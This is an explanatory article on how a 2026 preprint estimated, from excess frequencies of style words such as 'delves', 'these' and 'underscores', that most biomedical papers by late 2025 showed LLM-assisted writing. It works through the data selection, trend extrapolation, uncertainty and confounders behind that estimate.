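# How marker-word frequencies produced the estimate that 89% of biomedical papers used LLMs

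## The 89% claim and the idea of counting words

A large language model (LLM) is a program that generates and revises text on request. In November 2022, OpenAI released ChatGPT, the first LLM that the general public could easily use. Scientists soon began using it and its competitors to translate, polish and draft their papers. Few mention this in their papers, so we can't tell from the acknowledgements how common the practice is.

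In August 2026, Lena Holzwarth, Rita González-Márquez and Dmitry Kobak posted the preprint *Most biomedical publications show signs of LLM-assisted writing*. They counted words in 1,194,287 open-access papers from PubMed Central, the US National Library of Medicine's archive of full-text biomedical papers. From changes in word use, they estimate that 19% of papers dated 2023 had some help from an LLM, as did 52% of those dated 2024 and 77% of those dated 2025. For December 2025, the last month in their data, the estimate is 89%.

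That last figure has a standard error of 3 percentage points, so the usual range of two standard errors either way is about 83% to 95%. The standard error reflects random noise in the word counts and in the trend they are compared with. It does not include the chance that one of the method's assumptions is wrong, which is the more serious worry. According to 王 (2026), in *90%的生物医学论文有AI辅助迹象*, a news story in China Science Daily, Kobak initially thought the team had miscalculated and accepted the result only after repeated checks.

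The dates are publication dates. Journals take months to review and print a paper, so many of the December 2025 papers will have been written well before then.

### What counts as use

For the 89% estimate, a paper is LLM-assisted if an LLM wrote, translated or edited any part of its text, however small. This includes both a paper whose author used a chatbot to fix the grammar of one paragraph and a paper whose whole Discussion section an LLM drafted from notes, and word counts cannot separate the two. Andrew Gray, of University College London's library service, points out in 王's story that detection tools also cannot distinguish fully generated text from text that an LLM has only polished, which makes it hard for journals to screen out poor machine-written submissions.

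The 89% includes an unknown share of papers whose authors used LLMs only in ways their journals allow without disclosure, so it does not measure misconduct or broken disclosure rules. Many publishers ask authors to declare LLM use, but often exempt language editing. Wiley's 2023 guidelines, for example, did not apply to tools that improve spelling, grammar and general editing. According to Gray (2025), in *Estimating the prevalence of LLM-assisted text in scholarly writing*, the most widely accepted view is still that copyediting needs no disclosure, which leaves the decision to disclose with authors.

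### Why count words across papers

The estimate describes a collection of papers and can't show whether any particular paper used an LLM. There are good reasons why the authors did not try to classify each paper separately and count the results.

In 2023 readers found published articles that still contained chatbot phrases such as "As an AI language model", but only a few dozen among several million papers a year. Detection software can look for less obvious cases, but Gray judges that most such tools perform worse than experienced human readers, especially when someone has used an LLM designed to evade them. Detectors also raise false alarms. One flagged about 3% of computer science preprints from 2019, three years before ChatGPT, and just over 7% in late 2023. If its false-alarm rate stayed at the 2019 level, a back-of-envelope calculation suggests that roughly two in five of the late-2023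 flags were wrong. The rise is still evidence that something changed, but it can't be used to identify which papers were affected.

LLMs use some words far more often than human authors do, and when an author asks one to improve a paragraph, some of those words end up in it. Human authors have favorite words too, but there are millions of authors with different habits, so overall word frequencies shift slowly. A handful of chatbots make much the same word choices in every manuscript they edit, so the share of papers containing certain words jumps suddenly. The most famous example is "delves", which appeared in 28 times as many biomedical abstracts in 2024 as earlier trends would suggest. The share of abstracts containing "potential", a much more ordinary word, ended up 5.2 percentage points above the trend. Even "these", which was already in almost 60% of papers across all fields in 2023,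 became more common. Its frequency had never changed by more than about 2% from one year to the next, but in 2024 it rose by 2.7%. "Outwith", normally a Scottish word, almost tripled in 2023.

None of these words proves anything about a particular author. The frequency of "intricate", for example, rose by 117% in 2023, so by a rough calculation, a little under half of the 2023 papers that contain it would have contained it even at the 2022 rate. "Potential" and "these" are no use for judging a single author, since large numbers of people write them every day. Across hundreds of thousands of papers, though, chance fluctuations become tiny, and even a shift of a few points in a common word stands out.

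### The basic terms

A *marker word* is a style word, such as "delves", "potential" or "these", that became more common in papers after LLMs came into use. Style words can appear in a paper on any subject, while content words such as "masks" or "convolutional" depend on the topic.

The *observed frequency*, $q$, is the share of papers in a given period that contain the marker word at least once, so a paper that uses "crucial" ten times counts once. The *expected frequency*, $p_{\text{human}}$, is the share that would have contained the word if nobody had ever released an LLM. The *frequency gap* is $\Delta = q - p_{\text{human}}$. For "potential" in 2024 abstracts, Δ was 0.052. All three quantities can also describe a set of words, in which case a paper counts if it contains any of them. The *LLM share*, β, is the proportion of papers that are LLM-assisted. The 89% is an estimate of β, which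 nobody can count directly.

Nobody can count the expected frequency either. The blog post *What Fraction of Astronomy Papers use LLMs?* (telescoper, 2026) quotes a preprint on astronomy papers, according to which the frequency without LLMs "stopped being observable in November 2022". Researchers know the observed frequencies almost exactly because there are so many papers, but the expected ones have to come from a model, so every estimate of this kind is only as good as that model.

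### Where the idea came from

In March 2024, *ChatGPT "contamination"* (Gray 2024) reported an early count of this sort. Weixin Liang and colleagues had just shown that certain adjectives and adverbs had become much more frequent in peer reviews for artificial intelligence conferences. Gray took the twelve most unusual adjectives and the twelve most unusual adverbs from their tables, added twelve neutral control words such as "red" and "after", and looked up how many papers in the Dimensions database contained each one. The counts for most of the control words changed by no more than 5% from year to year, and their changes in 2023 were not unusual. That year, the count for "meticulously" rose by 137% and the count for "commendable" by 83%.

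To turn this into a number of papers, Gray compared the counts with an estimate of normal growth. Ten of the words, taken together, had appeared in 634,831 papers in 2022. That count had never grown by much more than 5% in a year, so a generous forecast for 2023 was 666,573. The actual count was 752,334, an excess of 85,761 papers. Other combinations of words gave lower figures, and Gray settled on at least 60,000 LLM-assisted papers, slightly over 1% of the year's output. The weak point was the word list, which came from peer reviews and so missed any word that LLMs overuse in papers but not in reviews.

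Kobak came to the problem from epidemiology. During the COVID-19 pandemic, official death tolls depended on how much a country tested and how it defined a COVID death. Karlinsky and Kobak (2021), in *Tracking excess mortality across countries during the COVID-19 pandemic*, worked around this by counting deaths from all causes in 103 countries and territories and subtracting the number expected in a normal year, which they predicted from 2015–2019 data. Peru shows why this is useful. Until early June 2021, its excess deaths were 2.7 times its official COVID toll. The ratio dropped to 1.0 when Peru widened its definition of a COVID death and revised its past figures.

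The method used to estimate excess deaths also works for words. Authors' disclosures of LLM use are unreliable, like the official death toll. Of the more than one million papers from 2023 that contained at least one word from Gray's broadest set, only 767 also mentioned ChatGPT, LLMs or similar terms, and many of those were papers about LLMs. Excess word use can be measured whether or not authors disclose that they used an LLM.

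The method shares a weakness with estimates of excess deaths, because an excess includes everything that changed, whatever the cause. In August 2020 a heat wave caused a peak of excess deaths in Belgium, France, Germany and the Netherlands that had nothing to do with COVID. Similarly, excess word use can include people who pick up words like "crucial" or "delves" from LLM-written text and use them in their own unaided writing. Kobak, González-Márquez and colleagues (2025), in *Delving into LLM-assisted writing in biomedical publications through excess vocabulary*, concede that their method cannot distinguish this from direct LLM use. They suspect that the effect is much smaller and slower, but they did not measure it.

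The 89% estimate builds directly on that study, which appeared as a preprint in 2024 and in *Science Advances* in July 2025. It covers 15.1 million English-language abstracts from 2010 to 2024 in PubMed, the index of biomedical literature. Gray had started from a ready-made list, but Kobak and colleagues checked all 26,657 words that were frequent enough and used the data to identify the unusual ones. For each word, they extended the trend from 2021 to 2022 forward to 2024. If a word had been in decline, they held its projected frequency at the 2022 level so that an end to the decline would not count as an excess.

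The search found 454 words with a marked excess in 2024, against 190 in 2021, when the pandemic's effect on vocabulary peaked. The kind of word also changed, which matters more than the number. In the pandemic years the excess words were nearly all content words, such as "respiratory" and "remdesivir". In 2024, 379 of the 454 were style words, which the 2026 preprint reuses as its marker words. A new writing tool could easily make words like "notably" and "within" more common throughout biomedicine, but a new research topic could hardly do so.

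The team then combined words into sets. A set of 291 rare markers gave a frequency gap of 13.6 points, and a separate set of ten common ones, including "across", "crucial" and "insights", gave 13.4. The average became the headline result, that LLMs had processed at least 13.5% of the abstracts of 2024, or about 200,000 papers a year. Since the sets had no words in common, their agreement is good evidence that the result is not a quirk of a few words. It is weaker evidence against other errors, because both sets relied on the same abstracts and the same way of predicting normal use.

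Unlike deaths from COVID-19, which all add to the count of deaths, LLM-assisted abstracts add to the count of marker words only if they contain one, and many don't. The gap is therefore a lower bound on the share of abstracts written with LLM help, which is why the "at least" is important. The news release from the journal's publisher, which appears in Scimex's *AI Chatbots might be helping to write more than 1 in 10*, wrongly presents the figure as an upper bound, "as much as 13.5%". Kobak and colleagues thought the true share was probably above 30%, closer to the highest of the lower bounds they had found in particular fields, countries and journals.

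The 2026 preprint keeps the comparison of observed with expected word use, but it moves from abstracts to full papers and aims at the LLM share itself where the earlier study offered only a floor. The calculation has four steps:

1. Collect the papers and record which marker words each one contains.
2. Use the years before ChatGPT to predict how many papers would contain those words if LLMs did not exist.
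3. Convert the gap between the observed and the expected frequency into an estimate of the share of LLM-assisted papers.
4. Repeat this for larger and smaller sets of marker words, discard the sets that give unreliable results, and keep the highest estimate that remains.

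## The papers and the words that go in

### From seven million papers to 1.2 million

All papers in PMC are free to read, but only some are free to download and analyze in bulk. The library offers these as a separate collection, the *PMC Open Access Subset*, made up of journal articles and preprints under Creative Commons or similar licenses. *Most biomedical publications show signs of LLM-assisted writing* (Holzwarth, González-Márquez and Kobak, 2026) used the version released on January 23, 2026, with papers dated up to the end of December 2025.

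To be included, a paper had to be in English and have a date, an abstract, and sections called Introduction, Methods, Results and Discussion. The abstract and each of the four sections had to contain at least 250 characters, or about 40 words.

| Step | Papers left |
|---|---|
| Release of January 23, 2026 | 7,125,722 |
| English, dated, with an abstract and all four sections | 1,602,404 |
| Dated 2017 to 2025 | 1,194,287 |

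Journals use different headings for the same section, so the researchers standardized them first. For example, "Findings" and "Main results" became Results, and "Experimental methods" became Methods. They treated an untitled opening section as the Introduction and dropped any other untitled section. They needed consistent sections across papers to compare, say, Methods sections with Discussion sections.

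These strict requirements removed more than three quarters of the collection before Holzwarth and colleagues set aside the older papers. In *How much are LLMs changing the language of academic papers after ChatGPT?* (2026), Kayvan Kousha and Mike Thelwall tracked 12 LLM-associated terms in over 2.4 million open-access PMC publications from January 2021 to July 2025. By a rough calculation, that is four times as many papers per year as Holzwarth and colleagues kept.

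The median abstract in the final sample has 248 words, and the median full paper has 5,156. "Full paper" means the four sections joined together, without the abstract. 5% of full papers have fewer than about 2,500 words, and 5% have more than about 10,700.

Three journals supply a sixth of the sample: *Scientific Reports* (8.1%), *Nature Communications* (4.7%) and *PLoS ONE* (3.9%). All three publish work from across the natural sciences, so not every paper in the archive is strictly biomedical. Another 1.8% are preprints that funders required authors to upload. If a journal in PMC later publishes such a preprint, both versions stay in the archive and the same work can count twice. There are at most about 21,500 preprints among the 1.2 million papers, so double counting can't change the result much.

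### Can these papers stand for all of biomedicine?

The sample leaves out most papers that only subscribers can read. Authors deposit accepted manuscripts of some of these in PMC under their funders' policies. But according to *PMC Article Datasets*, the library's overview of its collections, the Open Access Subset includes such manuscripts only if they have a Creative Commons license. The four-section rule also excludes most reviews, case reports, editorials and letters, and probably many research papers that combine Results and Discussion under one heading. Papers in other languages are missing too.

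In 王's story, Kyle Siler of the University of Toronto and other outside researchers found the high estimate plausible, given how widely people now use LLMs. They also cautioned that the data may not represent the whole scientific literature and that a full picture will require more analysis. The sample averages about 133,000 papers a year, roughly one in eleven of the 1.5 million or so that PubMed adds.

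Some evidence suggests that this small sample leans toward journals with more LLM use. In the 2024 abstracts that Kobak and colleagues studied, the frequency gap was 21 percentage points in journals from MDPI and 20 in those from Frontiers, two large open-access publishers. It was 13.5 points in PubMed as a whole and only 7 in *Nature*, *Science* and *Cell* combined. A separate study, reported by Physics World, found that the use of AI writing tools grew particularly fast in journals with a lot of open-access publishing.

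The real differences may be smaller than these. Kobak and colleagues point out that new writing habits appear sooner in journals with quick review, and that some authors are better than others at removing words that sound like a chatbot. Even so, 89% is more likely to be too high than too low as a figure for all biomedical research papers. It is hard to guess whether it is too high or too low for reviews and case reports, because they contain different kinds of prose and Holzwarth and colleagues did not measure them.

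### What a December 2025 date means

The 89% comes from the papers of a single month, so the way papers are dated matters. Some records give only a month or a season, and the authors set these to the first day of that month or season. This keeps a paper marked "Dec 2025" in the right month, but a paper from a fall issue may count as a September paper even if it came out in November. Because LLM use was rising, including these later papers could slightly raise the estimate for the first month of a season, but it should hardly affect the yearly figures.

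The delay between writing and publication is a bigger issue. Computational journals often publish faster than clinical ones, and prestigious journals with thorough review tend to be slow. The papers published in December 2025 therefore include some finished a few months earlier and others that spent a year or more in review. Authors also revise during review, so they can use an LLM on a paper long after first submitting it. The delay also helps, because nearly all papers published in 2022, even those from December, were finished before ChatGPT existed.

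Dating papers by submission would get closer to the time of writing, but it can misdate wording added in later revisions. Saad and Ting (2026), in *More than half of recent astronomy papers are written with language-model assistance*, dated 207,111 astronomy papers by the day each was first posted on a preprint server, but analyzed the text of each paper's latest revision. If an author posted a paper in 2019 and revised it with an LLM in 2024, the new wording counts as writing from 2019, when the method assumes nobody used an LLM.

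The data may also be missing some papers from December, because the library released the collection 23 days after the month ended. If some journals deposit their papers weeks or months after publication, their December papers would not have been in the collection, and the sample for that month would over-represent journals that deposit quickly. It is not known whether this happened on any scale or how it would affect the estimate.

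Someone could check this by repeating the December calculation with papers that arrived later, but that has become less convenient. The National Library of Medicine announced in *Changes to PMC Article Dataset Distribution Services Coming in 2026* (NLM Technical Bulletin, 2026) that it would stop offering bulk packages. It removed the old files in the week of August 24, less than two weeks after the preprint's date. Anyone without a copy of the January release would have to reconstruct it from the individual articles, which are still available.

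### Finding the marker words

The 379 marker words come from the earlier study of PubMed abstracts. Kobak and colleagues first removed text that was not part of the abstracts, such as copyright lines and instructions on how to cite the paper, from 286,744 of them. When a journal starts adding a line like that to every abstract, the line's words can look like a sudden change in writing style. The team then recorded which words each abstract contained. They treated every spelling as a separate word, and for the main analysis they ignored words found in fewer than one in 10,000 abstracts in 2023 or 2024.

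For each remaining word they calculated the frequency gap Δ and also the ratio of the observed to the expected frequency:

$$r = \frac{q}{p_{\text{human}}}.$$

The ratio $r$ is useful for finding rare words, and the gap Δ for finding common ones. If a word goes from 0.1% to 1% of abstracts, its ratio is 10 but its gap is only 0.9 percentage points. If another goes from 50% to 60%, its gap is 10 points but its ratio is only 1.2. In 2024, "underscores" stood out with a ratio of 13.8, and "findings" with a gap of 4.1 points.

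A word counted as an excess word if its gap was above one percentage point or its ratio passed a cut-off that depended on how common the word was:

$$\Delta > 0.01 \quad \text{or} \quad \log_{10} r > \frac{\log_{10} 2}{4}\,\lvert \log_{10} q \rvert.$$

By this rule, a word in one of every 10,000 abstracts had to be at least twice as frequent as expected, and a word in 1% of abstracts at least 1.41 times as frequent. The team chose these limits so that most words in the years before the pandemic fell well below them. From 2013 to 2019, no word had a gap of more than one percentage point.

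A word can have a large excess because of events rather than a change in how people write. "Zika," for example, had a ratio of 40.4 in 2017 because of an epidemic. To separate such cases from changes in style, Kobak and colleagues classified the 900 words that had passed the cut-offs in any year from 2013 to 2024. They listed the words alphabetically and hid the years, so that a word's rise after ChatGPT could not influence its label. They labeled about 51% as content words and 45% as style words, and left the few ambiguous ones unlabeled. The labels are still a matter of judgment, but the full list was published with the code, so anyone can check them.

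Two thirds of the 379 style words from 2024 are verbs. Each form of a word is its own entry, so "delve", "delves", "delving" and "delved" count as four, and the list contains fewer separate clues than entries. Merging such forms reduces that year's full list of excess words, which also includes content words, from 454 to 343.

The researchers deliberately did not generate any LLM text for this search. Doing so would have meant guessing which models scientists use and what they ask for, and a bad guess distorts the result. The drawback of their approach is that a word can get onto the list merely because its use rose at the right time. Reassuringly, the list includes "pivotal", "intricate", "showcasing" and "realm", which Liang and colleagues had identified from text written by LLMs.

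It is also somewhat circular to choose words because they rose in 2024 and then use them to measure a rise in 2024, so data from later years make a better test. Holzwarth and colleagues compared PMC abstracts from 2022 and 2025 and found that almost all of the 379 words had become more common. This test is fairly easy to pass, because a word already rising before ChatGPT would pass it too. Saad and Ting ran a stricter test in astronomy. They chose 34 words for their rise in 2023 and 2024, and 32 of them were still more than 20% above their earlier trend in 2025 and 2026.

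### Counting papers, not occurrences

Holzwarth and colleagues count each document with a marker once, so a single "notably" in a full paper's Discussion counts the same as thirty markers spread over the whole text. A marker can appear anywhere in the roughly 5,000 words of a full paper, compared with about 250 in an abstract.

This fits the question of what share of papers had any LLM help. It also prevents a few authors who write "crucial" in every paragraph from dominating the total. And it requires no assumption about how often an LLM repeats marker words, which must depend on whether it rewrote the whole paper or one paragraph.

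However, recording only whether a marker is present discards information. Saad and Ting object that this counts a short abstract and a very long paper equally, although the long one has many more chances to contain a marker, whether or not an LLM was used. They counted how often markers occurred relative to the length of each paper, and estimated that 54% of astronomy papers from 2025 were LLM-assisted. When they recorded only whether a marker was present, the estimate dropped to 47%. The simpler count won't necessarily give a lower estimate for other collections of papers.

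### A 2024 word list for 2025 papers

The list of words comes from abstracts, but the 89% estimate comes from full papers, where many of the words were already common. Gray found "potential" and "significant" in more than 40% of full texts from 2023. Neither word showed any unusual change that year, and in 2024 each rose by just under 9% relative to 2023. The list may also lack words that LLMs use unusually often in other parts of a paper, such as descriptions of laboratory procedures.

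The list is also tied to the LLMs that people used in 2024. According to *Beyond Via* (2026), a study of academic papers and LLM word choice, newer models have largely stopped using "delve" and "intricate". Most of the models in that study strongly preferred "furthermore", but the more recent GPT-5 nano did not. *How Did Writing Change At CHI?* (2026) covers 44 years of papers from a conference on human-computer interaction. In those papers, the use of "delve", "realm", "showcase" and similar words rose sharply into 2024 and then fell. Part of that fall may be due to authors avoiding words that have become notorious.

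*An LLM-Associated Register Shift in Korean Journal Abstracts* (2026) reaches a similar conclusion about Korean. The characteristic words of the five models tested depended mainly on each model's release year, not on the company that made it. Five models are too few to prove the pattern, but it suggests that a word list frozen in 2024 would undercount LLM use in 2026. The paper raises this problem with the 89% estimate, for which Holzwarth and colleagues kept the old list and adjusted only the frequency threshold for selecting words from it. Kobak's group had posted an updated analysis of excess words in abstracts in July 2025.

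The problem is probably limited for papers from 2025, because their authors will often have used models from 2024 or early 2025 and the marker words do not all decline at the same time. In astronomy, "delve" has declined since mid-2024, but "underscore" and "notably" were still rising in 2026. It is also hard to write 5,000 words without using at least one word from the set.

An outdated or borrowed list should, if anything, make the estimate too low. Saad and Ting compared 38 markers taken from studies of biomedicine and computer science with 34 they had found themselves in astronomy papers. For 2025, the borrowed list gave 67% and their own gave 80%. Both figures come from a quick approximation that overestimates in their model, so the gap between them is more informative than either one. The borrowed list's lower figure is consistent with LLMs leaving traces in astronomy papers that a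 list from other fields misses.

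## Predicting word use without LLMs

The expected frequency for December 2025 is a prediction that reaches three years beyond the last data from before ChatGPT.

### The fitted line

For each marker word or set of words, Holzwarth and colleagues use linear regression to fit a straight line to the observed frequencies from 2018 to 2022. Yearly estimates use five points and monthly estimates use 60. The team then extends the line to get the expected frequencies for 2023, 2024 and 2025.

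For "these" in abstracts, the line predicts a frequency of 33% in December 2025. The observed frequency was 50%, which is 17 percentage points higher. Ordinary drift is unlikely to produce a gap that large. Even three years of growth at 2% a year, about the fastest change Gray found for "these" before 2024, would raise 33% only to 35%.

The 2025 study of abstracts extended the trend from only two years, 2021 and 2022. As a formula, the rule that Kobak and colleagues used is

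$$p_{\text{human}}(2024) = p(2022) + 2\max\{p(2022) - p(2021),\ 0\}.$$

The rule responds quickly to a recent change in trend, but it doubles the difference between the 2021 and 2022 values, so one odd value in either year distorts the prediction. A line fitted to five years of data is less affected by any single year.

The newer method can predict that a word's frequency will fall below its 2022 level, which the older rule did not allow. Suppose a word's frequency fell by one percentage point a year and reached 20% in 2022. The older rule would predict 20% for 2025, while the newer method continues the straight line down to 17% and so estimates three more points of excess use. That higher estimate is correct if the decline would have continued without LLMs, but too high if it would have leveled off.

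For large sets of words, the line can be almost flat. Words from one set of 251 markers appeared in 83% of full papers in 2022, and the preprint's estimate for 2025 implies an expected frequency of roughly 84%. For this set, the method nearly assumes that the frequency would not have changed without LLMs.

### How uncertain the prediction is

Holzwarth and colleagues calculate the variance of the predicted frequency as

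$$\operatorname{Var}(\hat p_{\text{human}}) = \hat\sigma^2\left[x(X^{T}X)^{-1}x^{T} + 1\right].$$

$X$ is a table with one row for each point in the fit, containing the date and the number 1, and $x$ is the same kind of row for the date of the prediction. $\hat\sigma^2$ measures the points' scatter around the line. It is the sum of their squared distances from the line, divided by the number of points minus two. In the brackets, the first term accounts for uncertainty about where the line runs, and the 1 accounts for the new point's own scatter.

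For a straight line through $k$ points, the expression in brackets simplifies to

$$1 + \frac{1}{k} + \frac{(t-\bar t)^2}{\sum_i (t_i-\bar t)^2},$$

where $t$ is the date of the prediction and $\bar t$ the average date in the fit. In the yearly case, $k$ is 5, $\bar t$ is 2020 and the sum in the denominator is 4 + 1 + 0 + 1 + 4 = 10. The preprint gives only the general formula, but these numbers are enough to work out the standard errors:

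| Year | Years from 2020 | Value in brackets | Standard error |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2023 | 3 | 2.1 | 1.45σ |
| 2024 | 4 | 2.8 | 1.67σ |
| 2025 | 5 | 3.7 | 1.92σ |

If the yearly frequencies typically lie half a percentage point from the line (σ = 0.5 points), the prediction for 2025 has a standard error of about one point. A line through 2021 and 2022 alone would have a standard error of 3.7σ for 2024 and 5.1σ for 2025, but σ could not be estimated from those two years.

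With five points, σ is a rough estimate. The fit uses up two of them to set the line's height and slope, and the remaining three can easily give a σ that is 40% too high or too low. A proper 95% interval would therefore extend about 3.2 standard errors either way, compared with two when there is plenty of data.

The 89% figure comes from the monthly version, which has 60 points and isn't affected much by this. Its standard error for December 2025 is only about 1.12σ, although σ here is the scatter of single months, which is larger than the scatter of whole years. The formula also assumes that each month's deviation from the line is independent of the others. If word use ran slightly high for a year and then slightly low for a year, the 60 months would contain less information than the formula assumes, and the true uncertainty would be larger.

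The standard error covers scatter around a line of constant slope, but not a change in the slope. If people writing without LLMs had begun in January 2023 to increase their use of a word by half a point a year more than the old trend, the line would be 1.5 points too low by the end of 2025. This change could not be detected from the 2018–2022 data. Holzwarth and colleagues acknowledge that the extrapolation "becomes more tenuous as we move away from" the release of ChatGPT. Their estimates for 2023 are therefore the least vulnerable to this error, and the 89% for December 2025 is the most vulnerable.

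### Would the line have stayed straight?

One objection to a rising straight line is that it eventually exceeds 100%, which a share of papers can't do. For example, if a word set appeared in 80% of papers in 2018 and gained two points a year to reach 88% in 2022, the line would predict 94% for 2025 and 100% for 2028. A common remedy is to fit the line to the log-odds, $\ln[p/(1-p)]$, which have no upper limit. In this example, that gives about 92% for 2025.

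The straight line therefore predicts too many papers with markers in this case, so the excess is too small and the estimate of LLM use is too low. The two methods would give almost the same result for a nearly flat trend like that of the 251-word set. Holzwarth and colleagues also discard any set with an expected frequency of 99.9% or more. Small errors in the expected frequency still matter more as it approaches 100%, which is a concern for full papers.

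The pandemic is harder to dismiss, because it covers three of the five years in the fit. The marker list leaves out the content words that surged then, but COVID papers may have used style words at a different rate from other papers. There were also many COVID papers. Kobak and colleagues found that four words, "covid", "pandemic", "coronavirus" and "sars", together had a frequency gap of 6.9 percentage points in 2021 abstracts.

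The yearly fit predicts the 2025 frequency as a weighted sum of the five observed values from 2018 to 2022, with weights of −0.8, −0.3, 0.2, 0.7 and 1.2. An extra point in each of the three pandemic years, 2020 to 2022, therefore raises the prediction by 2.1 points. As a rough calculation, suppose that 7% of papers were about COVID and that markers were 10 points more common in them. That would have added 0.7 points to the overall frequency in those years and about 1.5 points to the prediction. If markers were less common in COVID papers, the prediction would be too low instead. Either error is small compared with the 17-point gap for "these".

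A change in the mix of authors' countries could also make the line's prediction wrong. In 2022, the 251-word set appeared in 93% of papers from the United States, 75% of those from China, 68% from Japan and 64% from Turkey. If ten percentage points of the archive's papers shifted from American to Chinese authors, the overall frequency would fall by about 1.8 points even if nobody changed how they wrote. The line already accounts for such a shift if it continues at its 2018–2022 pace, so only a change of pace causes an error.

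LLMs may have made it easier to publish in English and so brought in more authors from countries where marker words used to be less common. If so, the true expected frequency is lower than the trend line, and the estimate of LLM use is too low. Nobody has measured this effect for these papers.

### Style was already changing

A more awkward problem is that academic style can start changing faster or slower without help from LLMs. *How Did Writing Change At CHI?* gives an example from the papers of a human-computer interaction conference. The median share of titles containing at least one of 15 verbs associated with LLMs was 1.6% between 1990 and 2018. The share reached 5.4% in 2020 and 6.0% in 2021, then 11.4% in 2024, the first year for which authors could have used ChatGPT when submitting. Average word length also began to rise in 2021 or 2022, after barely changing for four decades.

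If the use of style words in biomedical papers similarly began to grow faster around 2020, a line fitted to 2018–2022 would average the slower years with the faster ones. Its slope would be too shallow, so the estimate would count some ordinary growth as LLM use.

The same study also has evidence that the later jump was new. Of 17 marker words in the body of the papers, 11 more than doubled in frequency between 2021–2022 and 2024, while all five control words stayed flat or declined. The rise was nearly as large in papers that never mention language models, so it did not come only from people writing about chatbots. But the conference's authors, topics and format were changing too. For instance, it replaced its page limit with a word limit in 2021, just when the words in its papers began to get longer.

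In October 2026 a larger study addressed the question of timing directly. Hubarava and Ineichen (2026), in *Accelerated Drift of Scientific Prose in the LLM Era*, analyzed 638,937 abstracts of preprints posted up to April 2026. They came from the artificial intelligence, statistics and quantitative biology sections of the arXiv server, where the data begin in 2015, and from medRxiv, a server for medical preprints, where they begin in 2019. For each word or other feature of style, they fitted an interrupted time series:

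$$y_t = a + bt + cI_t + dT_t + \varepsilon_t.$$

Here $y_t$ is the average value of the feature in month $t$, and $b$ is its slope before ChatGPT. $I_t$ switches from 0 to 1 in November 2022, so $c$ is the size of any sudden jump then. $T_t$ counts the months since then, so $d$ is the change in slope. Their standard errors, unlike the preprint's formula, allow for deviations that last up to six months.

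The frequency of "across" and "align" began to grow faster on all four lists of papers. In medRxiv, the slope of "across" rose by 3.1 standard deviations a year, where a standard deviation is the word's monthly variation before ChatGPT. "Delve" and "insight" rose sharply and then fell. A single change in slope describes that path badly, so Hubarava and Ineichen also extended the earlier straight line, as Holzwarth and colleagues do. Over 2023 and 2024, "delve" was on average 12.2 standard deviations above the line in medRxiv, "underscore" 7.7 and "potential" 3.0. "Across" was only 0.9 above it because most of its rise came later, and a difference that small could be chance.

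Hubarava and Ineichen tested whether the changes date from ChatGPT's release by moving the breakpoint from November 2022 back to January of 2018, 2019, 2020 and 2021 and refitting the model each time. The earlier breakpoints often gave a change in the same direction, which they take as a sign that style was already drifting. For "across" in artificial intelligence abstracts, the estimated change in slope was 3.0 with the 2018 breakpoint, 4.8 with the 2021 one and 6.1 with the November 2022 one. November 2022 gave the largest change in 19 of 20 comparisons.

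That pattern may mean that the use of "across" was already accelerating before ChatGPT, in which case a straight line predicts too little of it for 2025. But if the refitted series still included the years after 2022, the trend fitted from a 2021 breakpoint would include some of the later surge, and part of the apparent early drift would be due to later LLM use.

For the 89% estimate, the study supports a large change around the end of 2022, including in medical writing, but gives less support to a constant slope over the following three years. Hubarava and Ineichen extended their own lines only to the end of 2024. They also decline to attribute the changes to LLMs alone, since machine translation, editorial practices and fashion could all have contributed. In astronomy, Saad and Ting tried three baselines, which is sensible because nobody knows the right shape for the baseline.

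### People who pick up the vocabulary

If people adopt LLM vocabulary in their unaided writing, the expected frequency rises above the line and the method counts the difference as LLM use. The best evidence that they do adopt it comes from speech, where people can't paste in a chatbot's sentences. Yakura, Lopez-Lopez and colleagues examined podcasts in *Empirical Evidence of Large Language Model's Influence on Human Spoken Communication* (2024) and have since extended the study to episodes up to April 2026. They used software to select conversations that sounded unscripted, which left 824,634 episodes totaling 737,083 hours.

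The study used a *synthetic control*, rather than extending a trend line, to predict how often people would have said a word without ChatGPT. It combined other words that ChatGPT neither favors nor avoids, weighted so that their combined use closely followed that of the word in question before November 2022. The advantage of this method is that if something changes the use of all these words, such as a new mix of speakers, the comparison changes too.

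Between 13 and 18 months after ChatGPT's release, "delve" appeared in 44% more science and technology podcast episodes than the synthetic control predicted, with a 95% interval from 22% to 63%. The excess was 32% in education podcasts and 31% in business podcasts, though the education result could be due to chance. Sports podcasts showed no rise. Of the 36 words that ChatGPT favored most, 28 became more common in science and technology podcasts, and the increase was clear for 13 of them.

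The team found a similar rise in 360,445 academic talks on YouTube. Talks are weaker evidence because speakers often prepare them in writing and may use an LLM to do so. In *The Impact of Large Language Models in Academia*, Geng, Chen and colleagues (2024) compared more than 30,000 machine learning papers with over 1,000 conference presentations, which call for the same caution. They found words such as "significant" becoming more common in both, but the effect on speech was only beginning to show.

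Yakura and colleagues also ran an experiment in which 496 people played a picture-guessing game with a chatbot. The chatbot consistently used one of two synonyms, such as "mug" or "cup". After three minutes of unrelated puzzles, the players described new pictures aloud, with no chatbot present. They used the chatbot's word 58% of the time and the other word 23%. Only 15 had noticed anything odd about the chatbot's vocabulary. The experiment shows that people can pick up words from a chatbot quickly and without realizing it, but it did not test whether the habit lasts until they next write a paper.

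### Authors who avoid notorious words

The opposite reaction is to avoid words that sound like a chatbot. Geng and Trotta (2025), in *Human-LLM Coevolution*, counted words by month in the abstracts of 1,294,653 arXiv papers from 2018 to 2024. In March and April 2024, two widely read preprints named words typical of ChatGPT, including "intricate", "pivotal", "realm" and "showcasing". Those words began to decline in April. Geng and Trotta had pointed out "significant" that same month in a less noticed paper, and its use kept rising.

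Geng and Trotta conclude that authors kept using LLMs but removed the words that had become embarrassing. Another group had attributed the decline in these words to GPT-4o, which OpenAI released in May 2024. Geng and Trotta reply that a new model would have taken longer to affect abstracts.

They are probably right about how the decline began, but newer models must have contributed to it later. When Yakura and colleagues had GPT-3.5 revise arXiv abstracts, the odds that an abstract contained "delve" rose by a factor of about 380. The factor was 40 for GPT-4o and 0.7 for GPT-5, which means GPT-5 uses the word less than people do. If one human abstract in 1,000 contains "delve", about 28% of abstracts revised by GPT-3.5 would contain it, compared with 4% of those revised by GPT-4o. Authors who switched to newer models could therefore cause a steep fall in the word's use even if none of them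 deleted it.

*How much are LLMs changing the language of academic papers after ChatGPT?* found that "underscore" was the most prominent LLM-associated term in full biomedical papers. The study offers two possible explanations for why "delve" and "showcase" were less prominent: authors may be more likely to replace them, or LLMs may avoid them when they recognize an academic text.

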